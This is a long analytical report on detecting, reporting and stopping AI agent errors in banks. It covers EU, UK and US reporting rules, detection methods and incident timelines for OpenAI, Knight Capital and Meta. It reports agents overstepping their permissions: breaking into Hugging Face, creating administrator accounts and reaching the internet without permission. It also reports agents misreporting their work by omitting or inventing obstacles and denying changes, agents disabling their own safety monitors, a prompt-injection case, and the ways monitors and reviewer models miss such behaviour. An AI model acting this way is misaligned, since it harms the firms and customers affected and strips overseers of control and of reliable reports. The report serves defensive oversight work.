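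In the second case, the agent writes one customer's details on another customer's ticket, and the ticketing system emails the update to the wrong person. This is clearly an incident and a personal data breach. Whether the bank must report it depends on what the email contained. A first name and a £30 fee may pose little risk. A year of statements could reveal an illness, a debt or a home address, and the bank would probably have to notify the data protection authority and the customer. The bank must currently report emails that pose some risk but not a high one, and would not have to under the Omnibus. It would still have to document them, as a May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.

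The third case is the hardest to classify. The agent misreads the refund policy and pays £5 to each of 400 customers who were owed nothing. The bank loses £2,000, and each payment is well within the agent's £50 limit. On a literal reading of DORA, this could be a major incident. If the bank caps the agent at 100 refunds a day, the error takes four days, which exceeds DORA's 24-hour threshold for duration. If the customers live in two EU countries, the bank may also meet the threshold for geography, although it must consider how significant the impact was in each. Most managers would call the error an incident, because a system moved customers' money wrongly 400 times, but few would expect to report it.

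DORA's definition of an incident requires that the event compromise the security of the bank's systems. EU law defines that security by the systems' ability to protect data and services, and does not require an attacker. False refunds leave false entries in the bank's records, so the definition plausibly covers them. The bank's lawyers might disagree, because the right agent made the payments with a valid token. Two careful banks could reach different answers, and each should write down its reasons.

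In the fourth case, a complaint contains hidden instructions for the agent to copy five other customers' account histories onto the ticket, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent opens the five records and tries to post them, but the ticketing system rejects the update because the account numbers do not match the customer. No data leaves the bank, so this is a near miss. The bank should also treat it as an incident because a stranger directed its software inside the customer database.

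Because the agent opened the records, the bank has to consider DORA's rule on malicious access. If the bank's software had rejected the agent's request first, the case would be a simple near miss. The stranger never logged in and saw nothing, which is a good argument that no unauthorised access succeeded. However, the agent opened the records on the stranger's instructions, using valid credentials. If the supervisor regards that as access, the incident is major however few customers it involved. Otherwise, the bank can still voluntarily report the attack as a "significant cyber threat", meaning one that is likely to materialise and could do serious damage.

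### When nobody notices

Most of these deadlines start to run when the firm becomes aware of something, classifies it or makes a determination. If the bank never notices the 400 refunds, it never has to classify them, and the four hours never begin. A firm with poor monitoring may therefore file fewer reports than a careful one, so the number of reports is a bad measure of how well a firm controls its agents.

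Some rules limit a firm's ability to delay or avoid reporting by not reaching a conclusion about an incident. The FCA's general reporting duty applies when a firm has information that reasonably suggests a serious matter, even if nobody at the firm has concluded that there is one. The SEC expects a company to decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it. FINRA requires US brokers to report certain rule violations within 30 days after they conclude, or reasonably should have concluded, that one occurred.

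Late discovery can also make an incident more serious under DORA, because the European Commission specifies that firms must measure its duration from when it occurred, using their logs if necessary. If the wrong refunds began on 1 March and the bank first learned of them when a customer asked about one on 20 March, the incident would already have lasted 19 days and met the duration threshold before the bank started investigating.

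A firm that meets every reporting deadline may still have broken other rules. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data whether or not a breach comes to light. US brokers must have a reasonably designed supervisory system, and FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may exceed their intended authority and that their multi-step work can be hard to trace. If a broker's agent sends clients' data to the wrong people for six months before the firm notices, the firm can say it did not report the leak earlier because it did not know, but it must still explain why its supervision missed it.

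### Where the rules fit agents badly

Legislators wrote most of these rules with break-ins and outages in mind, but an agent can do harm while every system stays up and every credential is valid. The US bank regulators' 36-hour rule is the clearest example, because it depends on serious disruption to a bank's operations. An agent that sends customers' statements to the wrong people for months may never cause such disruption.

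DORA deals better with harm that builds up gradually. Firms must treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, except for the smallest ones and some others under simplified rules. This works for an agent that repeats the same small mistake, but only if the bank recorded the mistakes and recognises their common cause. The agent might record 400 different reasons for the refunds when the real cause was a change of model in February.

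DORA requires the bank's final report to include the root cause and when the bank fixed it. Finding that cause may take longer than the rules allow. A month or so is often enough for a crashed server, but if a model began to misread a refund policy, the bank may know what changed just before the errors without knowing why the model behaved as it did. To report truthfully, the bank might have to name that change as the apparent cause and explain which limits now prevent the same result.

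Agents supplied by vendors add another delay, because the vendor may hold the logs and see the problem first. The GDPR requires a vendor that processes data for a bank to notify the bank without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours. The bank's own 72 hours generally start when the vendor tells it. In the US, vendors must alert their bank customers about incidents that seriously disrupt a service for four hours or more, or are likely to, so this duty may not cover a leak that leaves the service running. New York's rule covers incidents at a firm's vendors, but the reporting period starts only once the firm determines that an incident has occurred. The new UK regime will require firms to notify regulators of material arrangements with vendors and to submit a register of them every year, according to A&O Shearman.

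A vendor's mistake can also be spread across many banks. Suppose 50 banks use the same complaints agent, and a faulty update makes it issue 40 wrong refunds at each. That is 2,000 wrong refunds in total, but each bank sees only its own 40 and may not need to report them. DORA's test for recurring incidents counts what happened at one firm, so it would not combine the refunds from all 50 banks. A bank can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to report errors in the agent's behaviour within a fixed number of hours, including errors the vendor first saw at another customer.

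## Why detection is hard and whether it is the weakest control

A bank cannot report an agent's mistake, or stop the agent because of it, until somebody notices. This is the main reason to think that detection is the weak point in compliance. The full argument has four premises:

1. An agent that does harm usually does it with a valid credential, so checks on its identity let it through.
2. Logs often name a person or a shared account instead of the agent, and each system holds only part of the story.
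3. An agent's normal behaviour varies, so abnormal behaviour is hard to pick out.
4. Reporting an incident and stopping the agent both wait until someone notices.

The argument that detection is the weakest control is strong for small errors within an agent's permissions, such as wrong £5 refunds. It is weaker as a general claim, because firms can fix some of the problems that make detection hard, and some failures are easier to notice than to stop.

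### Valid credentials

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. No attacker was involved in these cases, and Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative that its user did not intend.

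OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, gives a hypothetical example closer to banking. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The payments system cannot distinguish this payment from an ordinary one.

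The same gap exists when agents read documents. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a proposal from Google's security staff, gives the hypothetical example of a sales agent that requests a confidential strategy document. An ordinary access check would allow the request because the agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid identities. *Beyond Zero* proposes instead to judge each action separately and consider what the employee is working on. It includes no measurements of how well this design works.

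These examples make the premise plausible, but they don't show how often harmful actions use valid credentials. A valid credential only gets an agent past the identity checks. If the bank sets narrow limits in the payments and ticketing systems, those systems will refuse some harmful requests, and refusals are easy to log and alert on. Tighter permissions help with detection as well as prevention. They do little about a wrong £5 refund, because the agent needs permission to issue small refunds to do its job.

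### Names and logs

The simplest detection method is to write rules for the access log, which records who opened what, and the action log, which records what changed. The bank might set an alert for any refund request above £50, or for an agent that opens more than 60 records in a minute. Such rules are cheap and predictable, but they catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and usually only within one system.

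*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company whose agents worked across its sales, accounting, purchasing and staff pay systems. Each agent had approved permissions, and the agents passed every access review. But when a deal closed, they booked revenue and raised commissions before anyone had compared the deal's income with its full costs. In 87 cases the company paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. No alert fired for nine months. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on such controls, and they do not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the account.

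The record is harder to interpret when agents use borrowed identities, as with a refund in Dana's name that she never saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists untraceable actions as one of ten classes of threat from agents that manage computing infrastructure. It proposes linking every request, action and approval in one trace, but does not test this.

Firms can largely fix this problem. OpenAI lists the minimum a firm should record: who or what started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. If the bank also gave each complaint a number that appeared in every log, an investigator could link the four entries for the £30 refund in minutes.

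A missing name also hampers investigation more than detection. A refund to a customer who was owed nothing is wrong no matter whose name is on it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly treats finding an anomaly and diagnosing a failure as separate tasks.

### What is normal for an agent?

A behavioural baseline describes what an account usually does, such as how many customer records it opens in an hour. Software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alert when the difference is large. This can catch problems that no one wrote a rule for, if they look unusual.

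The results depend heavily on what the baseline measures. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested several baselines on security logs. A model of event sequences produced 1,425 false alarms a day before any filtering, and the paper's recommended system leaves it out by default. A much simpler baseline counted activity for each account, database table and hour of the day. It found 29 of 39 data thefts that were visible in a single log, with no added false alarms. When the count ignored the hour, nightly backups triggered false alarms.

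This method suits data theft, which often involves an unusual volume of data. Four hundred small refunds might also stand out if they came in one week, but a few a day would not. The paper leaves open how to build baselines that stay valid when software changes. A bank that replaces its agent's model may have to relearn what is normal just when it most needs to notice a change for the worse.

A bank can also compare an account with its peers. Valente and Zalewski give the example of an employee who opens 500% more files than colleagues do. But the complaints agent has no real peers. If the bank runs ten copies of it, all ten may make the same mistake and look normal beside one another.

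*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on staff computers, shows a more basic limit. The researchers ran the same script once under an AI agent and once under an ordinary program. The two runs differed only in the remote service they contacted, so any detector that ignored that service had to flag both or neither. The paper argues that the useful question is whether a tool is authorised, and that this cannot be determined from its behaviour. Refunds pose the same difficulty, because a correct £30 refund and a wrong one can look identical in the payments log, and staff can distinguish them only by checking the customer's fee history.

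Even so, the premise that agents' behavior varies too much fits a general-purpose assistant better than the complaints agent. An assistant may read contracts in the morning and book travel in the afternoon. The complaints agent normally opens one customer's record and makes at most one refund per case, so its behavior may vary less than Dana's. Counting the records opened per complaint could well reveal that it had looked up two strangers with the same surname.

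### What waits for someone to notice

Most reporting deadlines run from when a firm becomes aware of an incident or classifies it, and a manager will rarely stop an agent that seems to be working. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that detection matters for compliance. It covers 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The organisations' own monitoring found only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the rest.

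In 87.5% of the incidents that organisations had detected themselves, the paper also found signs that the organisation had at least partly met the EU AI Act's duty to monitor a system after launch, against 5.3% of the other incidents.

Both results are weaker than they look. Errors that a bank finds and fixes itself seldom end up in a public database, so the 5% is probably far below the true share of incidents that firms detect themselves. The authors acknowledge this, and also that 24 incidents is a small group from firms that may be better run in general. The comparison is also partly circular, because their software counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as compliant. The sample also covers many kinds of AI system, few of which resemble an agent with a bank login.

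Some limits stop an agent even if no one has noticed a problem. A cap of 100 refunds a day stops the agent after the hundredth refund, whether or not the refunds were correct, and an agent that needs an employee's approval cannot act while that employee is asleep. A bank with tight limits therefore relies less on detection to contain losses, but it still needs detection to report them.

### Two harmful actions in 200,000

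Suppose a bank's agents perform 200,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Those figures sound respectable, but in an average day the detector produces:

- 2 × 90% = 1.8 true alarms
- 199,998 × 1% = about 2,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take 167 hours, a full working day for about 21 people. Staff would soon start to skim the alarms, which would make the detector's 90% detection rate much less useful.

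If the bank cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, it gets about 20 false alarms a day and still gets 1.8 true ones. About one alarm in 12 is then true, and one person can check them all in under two hours. Catching 100% of harmful actions instead of 90% would add only one true alarm every five days. When harm is this rare, whether anyone can use the detector depends largely on its false alarm rate.

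The calculation treats every action separately, which is too pessimistic for repeated errors. If the agent makes the same mistake 400 times, the bank needs to catch it only once. But a detector that misses the first wrong refund may also miss the next 399.

### A second model as reviewer

Some firms have a second AI model review what the agent does. The reviewer receives the proposed action, or a record of the finished work, and rules about what is allowed. Unlike a fixed rule, it can assess whether an action makes sense for the task. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a reviewing model checks each action before it happens. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that this had become the standard setting on several plans.

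Anthropic's test results, reproduced by the blog gu-log (2026), show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The reviewer's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. The full process cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the 17% amounts to about nine misses and the true rate could be quite different. In a harder test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, the reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

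At the invented bank, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would still mean 800 false alarms a day. That may be tolerable if the agent can try another approach after a refusal, but not if a person has to review each alarm.

OpenAI's experience suggests that much lower alert rates are possible. It used a model to review its internal coding agents' work after each run, covering tens of millions of runs in five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that about 1,000 of these runs led to alerts of moderate severity. That is at most one in 10,000, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. The model also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence about problems that both they and the model missed.

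A model that reviews an agent's actions can share the agent's blind spots. For example, both may misread an ambiguous refund policy in the same way. OpenAI advises firms never to rely on an advisory check alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

### Checking against the business's own records

Reconciliation means comparing what the agent did with an independent record of what should have happened. Every night, the bank could match the agent's refunds against the fees the bank had charged twice. Refunds to the 400 customers who were owed nothing would start to show up the next morning. Reconciliation checks results, so it works even if the credential was valid and the behaviour looked normal. In PwC's example, a manual analysis of profit margins, which is a similar comparison, finally exposed the commissions.

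Reconciliation needs a record that is independent of the agent. If the bank compares each refund with the reason on the ticket, everything will match, because the agent wrote both. Reconciliation also misses harm that leaves the books in order, such as opening the wrong customer's record, and it can be slow. A nightly check limits the loss to a day's refunds, but PwC's company went nine months without one.

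Where no clean record exists, staff can check a random sample. If 4% of a month's refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 of them has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. But if only 2 of 200,000 actions are harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 0.1% chance of including either, so staff need another method to find rare, serious errors.

### Customer complaints

Some errors are visible only outside the firm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that no single organisation can observe every sign of harm and that some incidents are discovered only because affected people report them. The misdirected bank statement is one example, because the bank's logs may show only a routine email.

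Complaints are a poor way to find errors in the customer's favour, since few customers report a £5 refund they weren't owed. They also arrive after the harm. At the invented bank, complaints go to the complaints agent, so a customer who writes that the agent sent her someone else's details may get a reply from the same agent, and nobody else will hear of it. The bank should send any complaint about the agent's own work straight to Dana.

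### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy, such as a fake key left where an agent or intruder might look for extra access. Any use of it triggers an alert. Ordinary work never requires the decoy, so false alarms should be rare, which is very useful given the base-rate problem.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in November with AI agents attacking a mock records system. In one run, three of five hostile agents used the decoy, and the system revoked their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving it to them. Most of that time passed before the agents used the decoy, and the system revoked their access as soon as they did. It refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access.

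In a separate run, a legitimate agent also lost its access. It already had the correct credential but chose the decoy, apparently because the decoy looked useful. A human employee with a working key would have little reason to do this. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating decoy use as a strong signal but not proof, and choosing a response that is easy to reverse. The experiment's revocations lasted 15 minutes.

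Each of these runs happened once, on a single artificial system, with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. No hostile agent exported any records in the run with the three revocations, but all 90 attempts used a wrong address and would have failed even without the revocations. In another run, the agents ran out of time before the decoy could have any effect.

A more controlled part of the study measured the effects of prevention and detection separately. In 20 sessions with a real weakness in place, the attacking agent got the records every time. Once Ghifiardi removed the weakness, it failed in all 20 sessions. Adding a decoy could not improve on that, but it led the system to identify and cut off the agent in 19 of 20 sessions. For a bank, this suggests that decoys are useful alongside good permissions but can't replace them. A decoy would never catch the complaints agent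 paying wrong refunds, because that requires no extra access.

### The methods on the four cases

The last section's four cases show how differently these methods perform. The entries below are judgements about the invented bank, not test results.

| Method | Opens strangers' records | Sends details to the wrong customer | Pays 400 wrong refunds | Follows hidden instructions in an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
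| Rules on logs | No, the agent had permission | No | No, each was within its limit | Yes, after the ticketing system refuses the update |
| Baseline | Perhaps, if it counts records per complaint | No | Perhaps, if refunds jump | Perhaps, if it counts records per complaint |
| Second model | Probably | Perhaps | Not if it misreads the policy too | Probably |
| Reconciliation | No | No | Yes | No |
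| Canary credential | No | No | No | Only if the agent uses the decoy |
| Customer complaints | No | Probably | Rarely | No |

A bank could reasonably start with rules, nightly reconciliation and a separate route for complaints about the agent. These controls are cheap and cover three of the cases. Lookups of strangers' records are the hardest to catch because they don't change any data and no customer learns of them.

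### Why not ask the agent?

An agent usually finishes a task with a summary of what it did. A summary that reports no errors is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Summaries still save time, and any error the agent does report is worth following up.

Recent models still omit problems when they report on their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models' system card, OpenAI's safety report on them, describes both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduce these omissions.

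At the bank, the obstacle might be a customer database that doesn't respond. The agent refunds £30 anyway and writes "duplicate charge confirmed" on the ticket. Dana reads only the ticket, so she has no reason to doubt it. The bank's software should record the failed lookup independently of the agent and raise an alert when a refund is made without a successful lookup.

Agents' reports can also be false. OpenAI researchers quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* say that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, and that monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions. In an October case covered by Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), an agent left an important change out of its report, then denied making it when the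 user asked directly. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not established whether the agents in its October disclosure were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid oversight.

These findings come from coding and research work, and nobody has shown how often the same behavior would occur when agents handle customer complaints. Even so, they are enough to rule out relying on an agent's own account as the only evidence.

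### Is stopping or the inventory weaker?

There is a good case that stopping agents is a weaker control than detecting them. In Kiteworks' survey, more organisations could monitor their agents than contain them. In a September incident at OpenAI, monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after a model in training reached the internet without permission, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A faster response could have shortened the incident by much more than faster detection.

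The incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied suggest, by contrast, that organisations could withdraw a system once they had a reason to, but often lacked the means to find that reason themselves. In 57.5% of the incidents, the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had become public. Only 9.4% showed signs of continuous monitoring. However, the researchers used software to infer both figures from words in public reports. Withdrawing a product over several weeks is also much easier than halting an agent in the middle of a payment.

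The agent inventory is the other candidate for the weakest control. A bank cannot set a baseline for an agent it does not know about, and such an agent may well be using an employee's login. The Cloud Security Alliance found that most organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with listing every agent. A bank also needs an inventory to stop an agent, because someone has to know which credentials to revoke. But a complete inventory would not have helped PwC's company much, because the company had approved all the agents involved.

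No study has compared the three controls in the same firms, so a general ranking would be guesswork. For the complaints agent, which is on the bank's list and has a £50 limit, detection is probably the weakest, because the agent's most likely errors are small, permitted and easy to overlook. If the same agent could make large transfers, the bank might notice a wrong transfer within seconds and still be too late to stop it. A bank that keeps finding agents it never listed should fix its inventory first.

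## How past incidents were noticed and stopped

Few firms have published enough about an incident to show how long each part of the response took. OpenAI published this detail in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. The US securities regulator published it for Knight Capital, a broker whose trading software ran out of control in 2012. Press reports and legal filings cover two incidents at Meta. There seems to be no public account of a bank's own AI agent going badly wrong, so these are the nearest cases.

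### Five moments in an incident

A single figure for "response time" can hide where the delay was. It helps to date five moments separately, shown here for the 400 wrong refunds:

| Moment | Meaning | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | Evidence of the problem reaches the firm, whether or not anyone understands it | A customer's email mentions an unexpected £5 |
| Recognition | Someone at the firm realises that something is seriously wrong | Dana finds the same error in other accounts |
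| Escalation | The news reaches someone who can order a stop | Dana calls the head of complaints |
| Decision to stop | That person gives the order | The head of complaints orders the agent off |
| Complete stop | The agent and everything it started have no further effects | The payments system handles the last queued refund |

The moments do not always come in this order. A daily cap can stop the agent before anyone recognises a problem, and staff who recognise one can decide to let the agent continue. The delays also have different remedies. A firm where a signal goes unread for a week needs better alerts or more people to read them, but better alerts will not help if a stop takes a week after someone orders it.

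### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work without internet access, but they got online. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material that would help them solve the tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

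| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first signal |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff see agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | 0 |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 |
| 4 July | The server that the agents use for messages goes down | 39 |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials | 40 |
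| 7 July | Tests resume | 42 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 51 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 55 |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of models has stopped | 58 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it | 60 |
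| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more copy from the same family | 64 |

Staff had evidence of unusual behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. The agents had been exchanging messages since 12 May, two weeks before anyone noticed. OpenAI had given them a shared credential to fetch software from the server, so they could exchange messages without exploiting a flaw.

The alert on 27 June was a good opportunity to prevent the break-in, which began 14 days later. The software had detected agents probing the internal network. Responders correctly traced this to one of the hacking tests and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still let the test run, plausibly because probing a network looks like ordinary work for an agent taking a hacking test.

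Staff found signs that someone had taken over the server only while repairing it, after the agents' traffic brought it down late on 4 July. They had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the flaws they had found and removed the shared credential from new work. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

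The quick repair dealt with the server but not the agents' behaviour. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen messages in May and responders had described the board in June. Escalation within OpenAI failed, so the information did not reach the people who needed it.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert on 19 July concerned odd activity inside OpenAI and did not link it to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two firms found the connection nine days after the break-in began, when OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in its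 investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI's response on 19 July was much faster than in June, but responders still took 5 hours and 34 minutes after the 12:03 UTC alert to begin stopping the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the security monitoring software. One agent also created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

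The complete stop took another ten days. Staff reported on 23 July that all work using the model family had ended, but OpenAI found another copy on 29 July. Staff may have missed it because it had little traffic. A bank could also miss a copy of the complaints agent that handles only a few emails a week.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that teams receiving a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have required a pause on 27 June, when the alert was genuine. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but an alert two weeks before the break-in did not prevent it, so the pause rule is probably the more important change. The rule may not yet work reliably. In OpenAI's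 September incident, the run continued for hours after an alert, although the rule may not have covered that alert.

### How far the OpenAI case applies to banks

The agents were in a research environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model behind most of the break-in was a prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. A bank's complaints agent has a narrower job and usually more safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how likely a bank's agent is to attack another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models hacking real systems, but those cases occurred in testing too.

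How staff responded is more relevant to banks, because on-call staff everywhere have to decide whether a strange alert justifies interrupting work, often with incomplete information. The comparison is still imperfect. Staff who run hacking tests expect odd behaviour, so they may tolerate more of it than a bank would. But bank staff could be more reluctant to stop an agent, because doing so can leave customers waiting, while stopping a test inconveniences a few researchers.

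OpenAI is also the main source for its own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excludes the signals in May and June and the shutdown that began on 19 July. OpenAI's account of these periods is more believable because it is unflattering. The company concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

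### Knight Capital

The Knight Capital incident shows what a slow decision can cost a regulated firm. Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the software that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges began sending orders that nobody wanted. The software did not use AI. These details come from the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

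A technician at Knight Capital missed one of the eight servers that ran its trading software when installing new code. An old, faulty program on that server kept buying and selling after it had filled each customer's order. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

The first signal came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system at Knight started sending emails that named the order software and described an error. It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. Staff generally did not read them, and did not use them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

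When trading started, Knight's senior staff quickly saw a very large position building up in one account. But the account held trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so its technology team looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off the old program on those servers as well.

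Knight could have disconnected the software without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do so. Even with that guidance, Knight would have lost around $50 million at the average rate if staff had taken five minutes to decide. An automatic limit could have worked much faster. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, and at that pace the account would have passed its limit within a second.

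Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. OpenAI's repair of its server in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

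### Two incidents at Meta

In March 2026 an employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. A second employee followed the advice and changed some settings. For nearly two hours, employees could open company and user data they weren't authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

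The public reports give the length of the exposure but not when each step of the response happened. Shutting down the agent would not have ended the exposure, because somebody had to reverse the changes an employee had made after relying on the agent's answer. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* said that the agent had done nothing except provide a response, and that the employee knew it came from a bot. The same thing could happen at the invented bank if the complaints agent gave Dana a wrong summary and she closed the wrong customer's account.

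The second incident involved an AI support tool that helped Instagram users get back into their accounts. Of these cases, it is the most like the complaints agent, because the tool dealt with customers and had power over their accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20000 accounts* explains that the tool sent password reset links without checking that the email address belonged to the account. Attackers used this to take over other people's accounts. The faulty check was in separate code, not in the AI model.

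According to the Maine Attorney General (2026), the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days later. Meta counted up to 20,225 affected accounts, but some of these may have been accounts that their owners were recovering. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method spread on Telegram on 31 May, and that attackers defaced the Obama White House's account that weekend. The timing suggests that Meta learned of the breach from this publicity, but its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), gives only the date of discovery and not how Meta discovered it.

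Once Meta learned of the attack, it disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and reset passwords. Disabling the tool alone would have left the attackers with access to the accounts they had already taken over.

### Have banks had such incidents?

Sources told Reuters in November 2026 that no bank had been affected by an incident like OpenAI's, according to the Hindustan Times. This is modest reassurance, because the sources were talking about agents that break out of their limits, not agents that make mistakes while acting within them. Banks also don't have to publish most of their incidents, and they may not have noticed some of them.

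The closest documented case in a bank involved an AI application but apparently no agent. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, detected that someone had exposed sensitive customer information through an AI application the bank had not approved. An employee was presumably using it to save time, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Two days later, the bank's parent company judged the incident material and disclosed it to investors. Those two days do not include any time the exposure went unnoticed.

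Banks have more experience with agents that belong to their customers. Some people give an AI assistant their banking password, and it logs in as them. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cites a banking source who said that banks typically spot and block these agents' transactions. The head of the broker Charles Schwab gets a daily report on blocked attempts. There are no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way.

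When a bank blocks an outside agent at login, all five moments happen in one automatic step. This works because the bank wants none of these agents on its site. It can't do this with its own complaints agent, which is supposed to log in, so the bank has to judge what that agent does afterwards.

### Where the time went

The four incidents at OpenAI, Knight and Meta had quite different delays:

| Incident | Longest known delay | What it took to end the harm |
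|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 54 days from the first signal to the stop that began on 19 July, with a partial stop on day 40 | Ending tests, deleting accounts, replacing credentials and finding every copy of the models |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of unread emails, then 45 minutes of trading | Stopping the orders, then dealing with the unwanted shares |
| Meta's internal agent | About two hours of exposure, with no public breakdown | Reversing an employee's changes |
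| Meta's support tool | 44 days from first misuse to discovery | Disabling the tool, cancelling links and resetting passwords |

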